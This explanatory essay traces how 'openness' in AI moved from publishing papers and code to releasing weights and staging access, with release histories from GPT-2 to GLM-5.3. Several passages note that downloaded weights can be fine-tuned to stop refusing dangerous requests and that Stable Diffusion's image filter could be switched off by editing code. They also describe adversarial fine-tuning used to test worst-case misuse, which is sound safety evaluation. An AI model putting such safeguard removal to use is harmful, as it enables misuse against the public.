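# How the meaning of openness in AI has changed, and what that does to safety norms

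## What "open" can refer to in an AI system

Openness in artificial intelligence concerns how much of a system its developer shares with outsiders, and on what terms. People have used the word "open" for at least four practices: publishing research papers, releasing computer code, releasing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and giving access in stages, starting with a few users. A reader of a paper learns how a model works, while someone who downloads the weights has the model itself. Many rules and arguments about "open AI" fit only one of these practices, so it matters which one a speaker means.

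### Where the word came from

The word "open" comes partly from science. In *The Historical Origins of 'Open Science'*, the economist Paul David describes how researchers moved from secrecy to norms that rewarded rapid disclosure in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. He attributes the change partly to patronage, because noble courts could not easily judge a mathematician's claims and relied in part on his reputation among other mathematicians. The modern definition in the UN Digital Library's *Open Science* entry is broader and covers practices that make scientific knowledge available, accessible and reusable for everyone.

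The other source is software. Programmers write a program as source code, which people can read, and a company can keep that code secret by selling only the finished program. The free software movement objected to this. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms every user should have: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to share copies, and to share changed versions. Studying and changing a program require access to its source code.

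"Open source" arrived later, as a more businesslike name. Peterson, in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, recalls coming up with it while executive director of the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, and credits the Linux programmer Todd Anderson with proposing it to the group. The Open Source Initiative's history (2006) dates the label to that group's meeting in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, shortly after the browser company Netscape announced it would release its source code. Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Initiative later that month, and it adapted the guidelines of Debian, a free operating system, into a definition. *The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) sets conditions for licences, ten of them since 2004, that secure much the same thing as the four freedoms without listing them. A licence must allow changes and redistribution, and it may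 not exclude any person, group or field of work, including business and genetic research.

Both traditions assumed that what was shared was enough for others to reproduce the work. A competent programmer can rebuild a program from its source code at little cost, but cannot do the same for an AI model with its source code alone.

### The parts of a system

A language model can be written as a function, *y = f(x, w)*, where *x* is the user's request and *y* is the answer. The architecture, *f*, is the fixed plan of calculations that turns *x* into *y*, and *w* is the model's weights, which may number in the billions. A new model starts with weights that are close to random. During training, the developer's code runs *f* on examples from the training data, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts *w* slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Almost everything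 the finished model can do comes from *w*, while the code for *f* may be short and produces gibberish without trained weights.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) sets out what access to each component lets people do. The table draws on its guide and adds the research paper and hosted access, which are not strictly components.

| Part | What it is | What it allows |
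|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A written account of methods and results | Learning the ideas and building something similar |
| Training code | Programs that define the architecture and adjust the weights | Training a model of the same design, given data and computing power |
| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learns from | Checking what went into the model; training a new one with the training code |
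| Weights | The numbers the model learns in training | Running and altering the finished model, given its architecture |
| Deployment code (or inference code) | Programs that load the weights and produce answers, often with filters against misuse | Running the model efficiently; seeing how the developer tried to prevent misuse |
| Hosted access | A connection to a copy on the developer's computers | Sending requests and receiving answers, within the developer's limits |

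The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, divides AI systems more finely, using a Linux Foundation list of 17 components. A developer can release or withhold each component separately, or release only part of it, and the law article *Unbundling AI Openness* (2025) gives each one its own spectrum of openness. This is why "open source", a term from software, fits AI badly. "Source code" could mean the training code, the deployment code or both, and the OECD considers it misleading to apply the term to weights, which result from training and contain no instructions.

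Software communities define source code as the form a programmer would prefer to modify. People who adapt an AI model usually start from its weights, because retraining from scratch costs much more. Weights therefore serve part of the purpose of source code, but they don't show how the model came to be the way it is.

### One model, released four ways

Imagine a company that has trained a language model with 70 billion weights and named it Heron.

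Suppose the company first publishes only a paper. Outsiders can study the design, look for errors in the reasoning and compare the reported scores with those of other models, but they cannot put questions to Heron. A rival that wants something similar has to write its own code, collect its own data and pay for its own training. The paper may also leave out knowledge the rival needs. Seger and colleagues include "tacit knowledge" among the components of a model, meaning the unwritten know-how of a laboratory's engineers, which is often helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced systems. The company cannot see what readers do with the paper, and retracting it does not erase what they have learned. Publishing a paper is therefore irreversible too, but it releases only ideas, and readers must still pay for training to turn them into a working model.

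Now the company posts Heron's code as well. Outsiders can see how the training worked, including details too small for the paper, and they can reuse or rewrite any line. They still can't run Heron, because they lack *w*. To get a working model they would have to train one, and in 2023 Seger and colleagues estimated the computing cost for a frontier model at $10 million to $100 million and expected it to rise much higher. If the company also releases the training data, outsiders could in principle repeat the training faithfully, at the same cost. They would probably end up with different weights, though their model might perform just as well.

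That price keeps others from reproducing a model only for a while. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million that year, but that an equally powerful model could be trained for about $450,000 by September 2022. Released code becomes more useful in practice as computing gets cheaper.

Once a company releases a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. Stored at two bytes each, Heron's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with suitable hardware can load them and run the model. They don't need the company's deployment code because, as the OECD points out, other developers can write a substitute or have a chatbot write one. Any filters in the company's code run only if the new holder chooses to run them. But few individuals own machines that could run Kimi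 K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion weights.

Outsiders who have the weights can study the model's answers and also trace which internal values a request activates. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, starting from *w*, on a comparatively small set of new examples to produce slightly different weights. Because most of the learning has already happened, this costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A hospital could fine-tune Heron on its own records without sending patient details to another company. Someone else could fine-tune Heron to stop refusing dangerous requests.

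Anybody can make a perfect copy of Heron, but if the company has withheld the training data and training code, nobody outside it can repeat the process that made the model. Some research is then impossible because the weights alone are not enough. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a researcher has to compare a model with its training data to find out how a bias in the data passes into the model.

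The company, meanwhile, cannot see how people use its model on other machines. If users run Heron on a commercial hosting service, the company may be able to arrange some monitoring with the host, but there is no host to work with when they run it at home. The company also cannot recall the model. It can delete its download page and ask other sites to do the same, but existing copies keep working, and people can share them directly. Releasing a corrected version does not help much, because nobody has to install it and people who exploit a flaw have a reason to keep the old one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February of that year, calls open-weight releases irreversible without qualification. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places release methods on a spectrum from internal use to full release, with the "irreversibility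 dilemma" starting at the point where the weights become public.

Staged access is meant to keep the decision reversible for longer. In this version, the company keeps Heron on its own computers and offers an API (application programming interface), through which other people's programs send requests and receive answers. It might admit fifty vetted testers in the first month, then university researchers, then paying customers, deciding whether to admit each new group based on what the previous one did. Outsiders can run the model, but they see only *y*. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. The developer keeps the altered weights and can read the training examples before using them.

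A company in this position can log requests, filter answers, close an account or shut the model down. Kapoor and colleagues say it can do these things "in theory", and the caution seems right, since a developer has to notice misuse before stopping it. The same control also affects honest users. When a company retires a model version, nobody can repeat an experiment that relied on it, and a filter may suppress the output a researcher wanted to study.

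Staging is a timetable that a developer can apply to any part of a system, including the weights. If the company sends Heron's weights to ten universities before anyone else, it has staged access, but it has also put ten copies beyond its technical control. From then on, it relies on contracts and the universities' computer security.

### Possession and permission

Someone can have a copy of part of an AI system without being allowed to use it. The licence is the legal document that sets out what they may do with it. *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) calls the parts "materials" and the rights to use them "permissions". Under a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, people may use, change and sell the material with few duties beyond crediting its makers. A "copyleft" licence adds the duty to share altered versions on the same terms. The company behind Heron could also write its own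 licence that bans commercial use. The weights would still be public, but the release would not meet the 1998 software definition, which does not allow a licence to exclude business use.

A large firm with lawyers will probably obey such a ban, but Kapoor and colleagues consider restrictions on downloaded models hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. Licence terms can therefore do a lot to shape competition but very little to prevent deliberate harm.

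Authors who care mainly about harm therefore tend to leave licences out of their definitions. Seger and colleagues use "open-source" for any model whose architecture and weights the public can download for free, a usage the OECD objects to. Attempts to standardise the vocabulary, such as the Open Source AI Definition of 2024 and the labels G7 ministers proposed in 2026, cover both a system's components and its licence terms.

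The four meanings accumulated over time, and all are still in use. They overlap even within a single company. In 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight models since 2019 but continued to offer other models only through its own services. Calling such a company "open" or "closed" is not very informative without specifying which model and which part of it.

The debate over each meaning of "open" returns to three questions: how much a release helps people who want to misuse the technology, how much it helps outsiders who study its safety, and whether it spreads or concentrates power over AI. The answers can differ because a single feature of a release has several effects. If nobody can monitor a downloaded model, a fraudster escapes notice, a safety researcher can run tests that the developer would have blocked, and a small firm no longer depends on a large one's permission. CSET, a policy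 research centre at Georgetown University, observes that people facing this uncertainty often fall back on the benefits or risks in the area they already prioritize.

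## Opening papers and code: what laboratories and journals said and did

The researchers and technology investors who announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 had in mind a kind of openness close to a university's. OpenAI (2015) promised to "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. The founders wanted AI to be spread as broadly and evenly as possible, and they thought a non-profit with no investors to repay could put that goal ahead of its own interests. Fortune (2015) that day contrasted OpenAI with commercially minded laboratories, which often published papers too but let business interests guide their work. An early mission statement, written when OpenAI had a staff of 60, describes publishing at leading conferences and open-sourcing software tools. However, the founding pledge let individual researchers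 decide whether to publish, and it did not mention releasing trained models.

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, gave a narrower reading of openness in a private email to Elon Musk and other founders. He was responding to an article about a "hard takeoff", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities grow so fast that people have little time to react. Sutskever argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enormous amounts of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup" to the email, which also said that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

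The public learned of this exchange in March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) released it in response to a lawsuit from Musk, who considered the company's deal with Microsoft a breach of contract (UPI, 2024). In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before Sutskever adds that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes", a clause included in VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*. A private email is better evidence of its author's views than a launch announcement is. But OpenAI chose this one to help win a court case, and it doesn't show how much weight the other founders gave to each reason.

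OpenAI publicly adopted a milder version in its 2018 Charter. It was still publishing most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The Charter does not list commercial advantage as a reason to publish less. OpenAI later said its leaders had known since early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, far more than they expected to raise as a non-profit. The Charter acknowledges a need for "substantial resources" but does not connect it to publishing.

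### Secrecy as the default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), went much further than OpenAI in withholding research. Under the policy in its *2018 Update*, most of its research became "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

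MIRI was looking for basic concepts and could not tell in advance which of them would also help people build more powerful AI. It illustrated the problem with two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the error in a calculation by computing an upper and a lower bound. It makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster, so a safety insight like it would be fine to share widely. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how researchers discovered the methods that can. MIRI thought its own insights might resemble either example, and that it could take years to find out which.

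The other reasons were more about productivity. Researchers tended to avoid ideas when they worried about where those ideas might lead, and they reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. Explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders also took time, and MIRI doubted that the outsiders learned much from it. It admitted that the policy would hurt its collaboration with outside researchers working on the same problems, and called this "a real cost".

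Sutskever's argument was about the last stage before a powerful system is built, when somebody might copy a nearly finished design. MIRI was cautious about early and abstract work as well, and it withheld papers unless somebody had a reason to release them, whereas OpenAI published by default.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted its executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that the main project behind the policy had "largely failed". Soares wasn't sure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The failure is weak evidence against secrecy, since ambitious research often fails when it is done openly too. But outsiders had not seen the work, so they could do little to help determine the cause.

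### How code became an expectation

Sharing code took longer to catch on than sharing papers. In 2007, few machine learning researchers released the software behind their results. *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (Sonnenburg, Braun et al., 2007) contrasted this with bioinformatics, where shared software was already the foundation for further research. The paper cited an informal survey in which about a third of authors in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* said their systems were unavailable. It also called the field's practice "extremely sloppy" because reviewers accepted papers too vague for anyone to replicate.

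The 16 authors, who included Yann LeCun, later Meta's chief AI scientist, expected open code to expose errors, make comparisons fairer and save people from rewriting the same programs. They conceded that hard evidence on open versus proprietary software was very difficult to get, and argued on moral and social grounds instead. They said the field had no standard way to cite a program, so researchers got little credit for polishing their code for release. They proposed that the journal review software as it reviewed papers. By November it had a track for this, which one of them, Fernando Pereira, welcomed in Earning My Turns' *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007).

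On 9 November 2015, a month before OpenAI's launch, Google released TensorFlow, a toolkit for building and training models. Dean and Monga (2015) wrote in *TensorFlow* that the toolkit's predecessor was tied so closely to Google's own computers that sharing research code was nearly impossible. They called the new system "completely open source", and its Apache 2.0 licence let anyone use it, including competitors. The release did not include the data or the data centres that Google used to train its own models.

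Facebook, now Meta, released a rival toolkit called PyTorch, and in 2022 handed control of it to the non-profit Linux Foundation. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 donations of AI software to that foundation and found that companies hoped to attract outside programmers, cut development costs and influence industry standards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that PyTorch's popularity had been "very valuable for us", because it made outside research easier for Meta to use. A study that Osborne cites found no net increase in activity after the handover. Meta contributed less, chip makers contributed more, and app developers and cloud companies contributed about as much as before.

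### Counting the code

In 2018 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, allowed authors to attach code but did not ask for it, and fewer than half of accepted papers had any. For 2019 the organisers wrote that they would "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose to 74.4%. Researchers had objected that some data were confidential, that some software belonged to their employers and that few people could afford to rerun the largest experiments. Even so, most papers with industry authors had code by the final deadline.

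The increase is large, but it is hard to say how much of it the policy caused, because there was no comparison group and code sharing was already becoming more common. The 74.4% figure is also self-reported. At the earlier submission stage, about 40% of authors reported providing code, and reviewers confirmed it for 71.5% of those papers.

*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) checked the code itself. It used a language model to search about 55,000 papers from five conferences for links, tried to download each project and had the model examine the contents. For NeurIPS 2021, two years after the new policy, its tables show that 66% of papers had a likely code link, the download worked for 48%, and 38% had training or test code. Much of the gap between the 38% and the 74.4% probably comes from dead links and empty folders, although some links may have worked when the papers came out.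 For three conferences in 2024, *Paper2Code* (2025) counted only links in abstracts and found them for 19.5% of papers, while *Position*, which searched the full text, found code for around half.

Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a marked decline in code sharing at all five conferences in 2025. Their tables show this clearly only for training code. The percentages below are shares of accepted papers, calculated from those tables. They compare 2025 with 2024, except for ICCV, which is held every two years and is compared with 2023.

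| Conference | Training code | Any code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 47% → 36% | 51% → 49% | 21% → 17% |
| ICCV | 46% → 35% | 48% → 41% | 30% → 25% |
| CVPR | 43% → 39% | 46% → 44% | 29% → 26% |
| ICLR | 49% → 45% | 52% → 51% | 22% → 22% |
| ICML | 40% → 39% | 44% → 44% | 16% → 16% |

Someone with only the test code may be able to confirm a score but can't see how the model was trained. Failed downloads may explain part of the drop at NeurIPS, because 2,067 links failed to download for 2025, compared with 858 the year before.

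Sharing code is still voluntary. Under the conference checklist printed at the end of *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026), reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. Some of the code that authors do post lacks clear permission for reuse. Of the three conferences studied in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025), NeurIPS had the smallest share of projects with a licence file in 2024, although NeurIPS asks for one in its guidelines.

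Help from a paper's authors may also matter more than access to their code. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt by the researcher Edward Raff to reproduce 255 papers without using the original code. He reproduced 63.5% of them overall, 85% of those whose authors helped, and 4% of those whose authors didn't reply. Authors who trust their own results may be more willing to help, so these figures may overstate the effect of their help. Still, the results suggest that much of what researchers need to repeat an experiment is in neither the paper nor the repository.

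### AlphaFold 3

A journal that requires code for publication must be prepared to reject papers that come without it. *Nature* faced that choice in 2024 with AlphaFold 3, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. Google DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021. It developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs, and their paper of 8 May included pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer cannot run, instead of the code. Biologists could use the model through a free website, but it allowed only a handful of predictions a day and barred commercial work. It also accepted only a limited set of small molecules, so biologists could not use it to test most potential drugs.

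*Nature*'s policy asks authors to make their code available, but the journal made an exception for this paper. More than a thousand scientists signed an open letter complaining that they could not test or build on the paper's claims without the code. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper, said he had asked for the code and never received it. *Nature* defended the exception in an editorial later that month. It argued that companies fund most of the world's research and development and that much of this work is never peer-reviewed, so journals should encourage companies to submit it. DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts before the release, but its vice-president Pushmeet Kohli told *Nature*'s reporters that the company also had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue its drug business.

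Within days of the paper's publication, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and it did so on 11 November. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, and academics could apply for the weights. This let other scientists check the work while protecting Isomorphic's business. Because commercial use was banned, the release did not meet the definition of open source used for software.

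By then the Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had released similar models, building on the published description. Teams with enough money and computers could train a replacement from a detailed paper, but academic groups without those resources had to wait for the original.

### Publishing less

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's size, design and training data. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 has about a hundred pages of test results and discussion of risks but omits all three, as well as the hardware and the training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. The Charter had given only the second as a reason to publish less. In an interview with The Verge that week, Sutskever said of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong." He said that competition was the more important reason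 for the time being, and that safety would become more important as models grew more powerful.

Google was also limiting what it published at about the same time. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff they could share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times, after speaking to seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers, reported that the laboratory held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had added layers of approval. One researcher said they could not imagine it now publishing the transformer paper, the 2017 Google paper whose design underlies most language models. Google DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and that its new rules preserved researchers' ability to do so.

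The Chinese company DeepSeek, however, described how it had trained its R1 reasoning model in a January 2025 paper, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September.

By 2026, the emphasis in OpenAI's stated principles had moved from publishing research to giving people access to the technology. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible and to release increasingly capable systems step by step, a strategy he traces to the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2. He promises to be transparent about changes to the principles, but none of the five mentions publishing research. Euronews (2026) compared the document with the Charter and also found a new priority on rolling out the technology broadly. Sutskever had taken a similar position ten years earlier, writing that everyone should have the benefits of AI but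 not necessarily the science.

The Charter's other prediction, that sharing safety research would become more important, has proved somewhat more accurate. OpenAI now runs a blog for alignment work that is too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper. *Hello World* compares the blog to a lab notebook and says it will carry work that OpenAI's researchers otherwise wouldn't have published. Outsiders can learn from such posts, but they often cannot repeat the experiments without details of how the company trained its main models.

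These documents all record the reasons people gave, and a company with both a commercial and a safety reason to keep quiet can honestly cite either. Readers can't tell from the documents which reason would have been enough alone. Cases where the two reasons would lead to different decisions are more informative. Some researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind was reluctant to publish findings that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. If that is accurate, safety is a poor explanation for it, but the accounts are anonymous and concern a few papers at one company. Sutskever's remark to The Verge is stronger evidence, because he had little to gain by ranking competition first.

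### What papers and code could do without computing power

Until around 2020, training was so expensive that a paper or code repository alone would have been little help to someone who wanted to misuse a language model. The cost was less of a barrier for well-funded groups. Researchers who opposed the NeurIPS code policy cited the game-playing system AlphaGo and Google's language model BERT as work too expensive to repeat, but Pineau and colleagues reply that other teams reproduced both within months.

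As training costs rose, fewer readers could act on a full description of a leading model, and those who could were richer. The details missing from the GPT-4 report would have been useful mainly to other large companies and to governments, so withholding them did more to slow competitors than to stop ordinary criminals, who could not have afforded the training. Secrecy would also have hindered the unscrupulous group with overwhelming hardware that worried Sutskever in 2016, so the safety argument has some merit, but it applies to only a small number of actors.

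Outside researchers gained more. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as those without, though better or more practical papers may also be more likely to come with code. The benefits were concentrated, with the top fifth of the projects that other researchers credited in their own code receiving 81.5% of the credits. Public code let safety researchers study training methods and test ideas on models they could afford to train, but they learned little about the largest systems this way.

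Free tools made it easier to enter the field, but they did little to change who could compete at the top. Osborne notes the argument that releasing more software will do little to redistribute power while a few companies control the chips, data and skilled staff. In *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, Paris, Guo and Moon report a concern from earlier studies that openness can strengthen a dominant company by tying developers to its products. Zuckerberg's comment to shareholders about PyTorch fits this concern, since Meta profits when other people build with its tools. But anyone may copy and change PyTorch, so a developer who depends on it is freer than one who depends on a company's private service.

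Most outsiders lacked a large model that somebody else had already paid to train. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked at the projects that researchers credited most often and concluded that much recent progress had come from large models with public weights, even when the developers kept the training code and data private.

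## Opening weights and staging access: release histories from GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights that could continue a short prompt for several plausible paragraphs. With the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, it released a paper and a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

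### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. Over the next nine months it published the weights of each, smallest first.

| Date in 2019 | Number of weights | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published the paper and listed the misuses it feared |
| May | 355 million | Offered the two larger models to selected research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a six-month review and a template contract for sharing models with partners |
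| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published partners' results and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

The pauses were supposed to give people time to study one model before OpenAI released a stronger one. Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people to rate the credibility of text written by GPT-2. The full model averaged 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the next size down. OpenAI wrote that the small gap between the top two made it "more inclined" to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another partner, fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company thought that was not reliable enough to use alone.

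Meanwhile, other people were building the model themselves. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish the result, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a full-size replication, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that plenty of others could do the same and that defenders needed a large model to help spot machine-written text. OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In September the software company Salesforce released the weights of CTRL, a language model slightly larger than GPT-2.

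For about the last eleven weeks of its schedule, OpenAI was withholding something people could get elsewhere, so the delay was by then more useful as a demonstration than as protection. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

OpenAI's fullest account of the episode is *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019). The company had monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. It also concluded that coordinating releases between laboratories was difficult but possible. The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret, because GPT-2's output often drifted off topic and may not have been useful to criminals, and skilled groups don't usually announce their plans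 on public forums.

### GPT-3 and the models built in reply

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's 175 billion weights. It described the model in a paper in May 2020 and opened an API to a limited group of testers on 11 June. Everyone else had to join a waiting list, which OpenAI dropped in November 2021. The company said it chose an API because sales would help pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run a model of this size themselves, and it could respond to misuse. It also wrote that releasing its models through an API "feels inherently safer" because it could widen access gradually.

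The API also let OpenAI see what customers were asking GPT-3 to do, whereas with GPT-2 it had searched forums for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) says that the company had concentrated on political disinformation beforehand, but that the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. The forecast made before release had missed much of what happened afterward, which is an argument for releasing models in a way that can be changed later.

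Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was the only outside company to get more access, announcing an exclusive licence to the underlying model in September 2020. Researchers who wanted to study the internals of a model like GPT-3 had to find someone willing to train another one. Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published models with 6 billion weights in 2021 and 20 billion in 2022.

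On 3 May 2022, Meta announced OPT-175B, its language model the size of GPT-3. In the accompanying paper, *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues argued that restricted access to large language models had kept researchers from understanding how and why they work. Meta published the training code, smaller versions of the model, and the engineers' logbook, which recorded crashes and restarts over the whole training run. But it gave the full model's weights only to researchers from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

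BLOOM, which followed on 12 July, did not require an application. More than a thousand volunteer researchers, organised as a project called BigScience, trained it in 46 human languages on a French public supercomputer. They wanted to show that people outside a few rich companies could build a model with 176 billion weights. Anyone could download the weights for business or research, but the licence prohibited some uses, such as giving medical advice or predicting whether a person would commit a crime. Users also had to pass the same restrictions on to anyone who received an altered version. Because of these restrictions, BLOOM did not meet the 1998 definition of open source software. BigScience considered the restrictions worthwhile because they gave it some control over harm, although it could not monitor users.

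### Releases that got away from their developers

Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, under a licence with a list of forbidden uses similar to BLOOM's. It gave the weights to researchers on 10 August 2022 and to the public on 22 August, but copies were circulating on the message board 4chan before the public date. The model ran on an ordinary gaming computer, and users could switch off the software's filter for sexual images by editing a few lines of code. The company's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told The Verge that users were responsible for behaving ethically and legally, and that he expected harmful images to be a very small share of the total.

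OpenAI was then offering DALL-E 2, a comparable image generator, through its own website with a waiting list. It dropped the list on 28 September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. The timing suggests a free rival made the list harder to justify, though OpenAI credited improvements in its safety systems.

On 24 February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights each, small enough for a university to run. Meta published the paper and the code for running the models, but again required people to apply for the weights. It considered requests case by case, for non-commercial research only. Meta said it wanted to help researchers who lacked large computers while guarding against misuse. On 3 March somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Another user then proposed adding the link to Meta's code page.

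LLaMA's weights leaked after a week. Meta sent takedown requests to some sites but could not disable the copies. Within another ten days, a programmer had made the smallest LLaMA run on a laptop, and a group at Stanford University had fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk. OpenAI had shared its larger GPT-2 models with a handful of partners, and nobody leaked them. Meta shared LLaMA with many more people, any of whom could leak it through carelessness or defiance.

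On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for research and most commercial purposes. Downloaders had to accept an acceptable use policy, but Meta no longer examined who they were. It argued that developers and researchers could find and fix problems faster if they could test the models themselves. But Meta delayed the version with 34 billion weights because, it said, it had run out of time to "sufficiently red team" it, or attack it to discover what harm it could do. Five weeks later, Meta published Code Llama, a set of programming models based on Llama 2 that included one with 34 billion weights.

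### How "open source" came to mean weights

Meta called Llama 2 open source. Stefano Maffulli, head of the Open Source Initiative, objected within days that its licence restricted some users and uses. He was right that the licence did not meet the 1998 definition of open source, but Meta's use of the term spread anyway, perhaps because Llama 2 gave most developers what they wanted, a model they could run and adapt.

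Zuckerberg made the longest case for the practice in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published on 23 July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. He compared AI to operating systems, where the free Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix that big companies once sold. He argued that customers wanted to adapt models to their own needs, keep their data on their own systems and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta also wanted to avoid such dependence, because it resented Apple's control over what its apps could do on iPhones. It could afford to give models away because selling access to them was not its business.

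On safety, Zuckerberg separated accidental from deliberate harm. He argued that open models should cause fewer accidents because more people can examine them. As for deliberate harm, if everyone has similar models, governments and large companies should be able to hold off smaller bad actors because they have more computing power. This depends on defence and attack benefiting about equally from the same model, which may be true of spam but not of a biological weapon. He also thought keeping models closed would do little to stop China, because its spies could steal the weights. Most of his other points depend on people having the weights, and very few on their having the training data, which Meta did not release.

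DeepSeek granted users more rights but disclosed about as little of what went into its model. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model with 671 billion weights trained to reason at length before answering, along with six smaller models trained on R1's answers. Under the MIT licence, anyone could also train other models on R1's output. DeepSeek called R1 a "fully open-source model" but published neither the training data nor the complete training code. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving technology, and that publishing earns a company respect and attracts talented people.

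R1 performed close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 31 January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not OpenAI's top priority.

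OpenAI's Sam Altman promised an open-weight model in March 2025, postponed it in June, and postponed it again on 11 July to allow more safety tests, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". On 5 August the company released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the Apache 2.0 licence. During the delay, OpenAI had fine-tuned the larger model for dangerous biology and hacking to test how harmful an attacker could make it, and judged that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. Altman said the release was partly motivated by wanting the world to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values.

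OpenAI was careful to call its gpt-oss models "open-weight", although "oss" usually stands for "open source software". Baptista and Chen of Reuters were less careful on 14 August 2026, when they described the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as open-source although nobody outside its developer's circle could download it yet. They evidently relied on the developer's promise to release the weights two weeks later.

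### Meta keeps a model back

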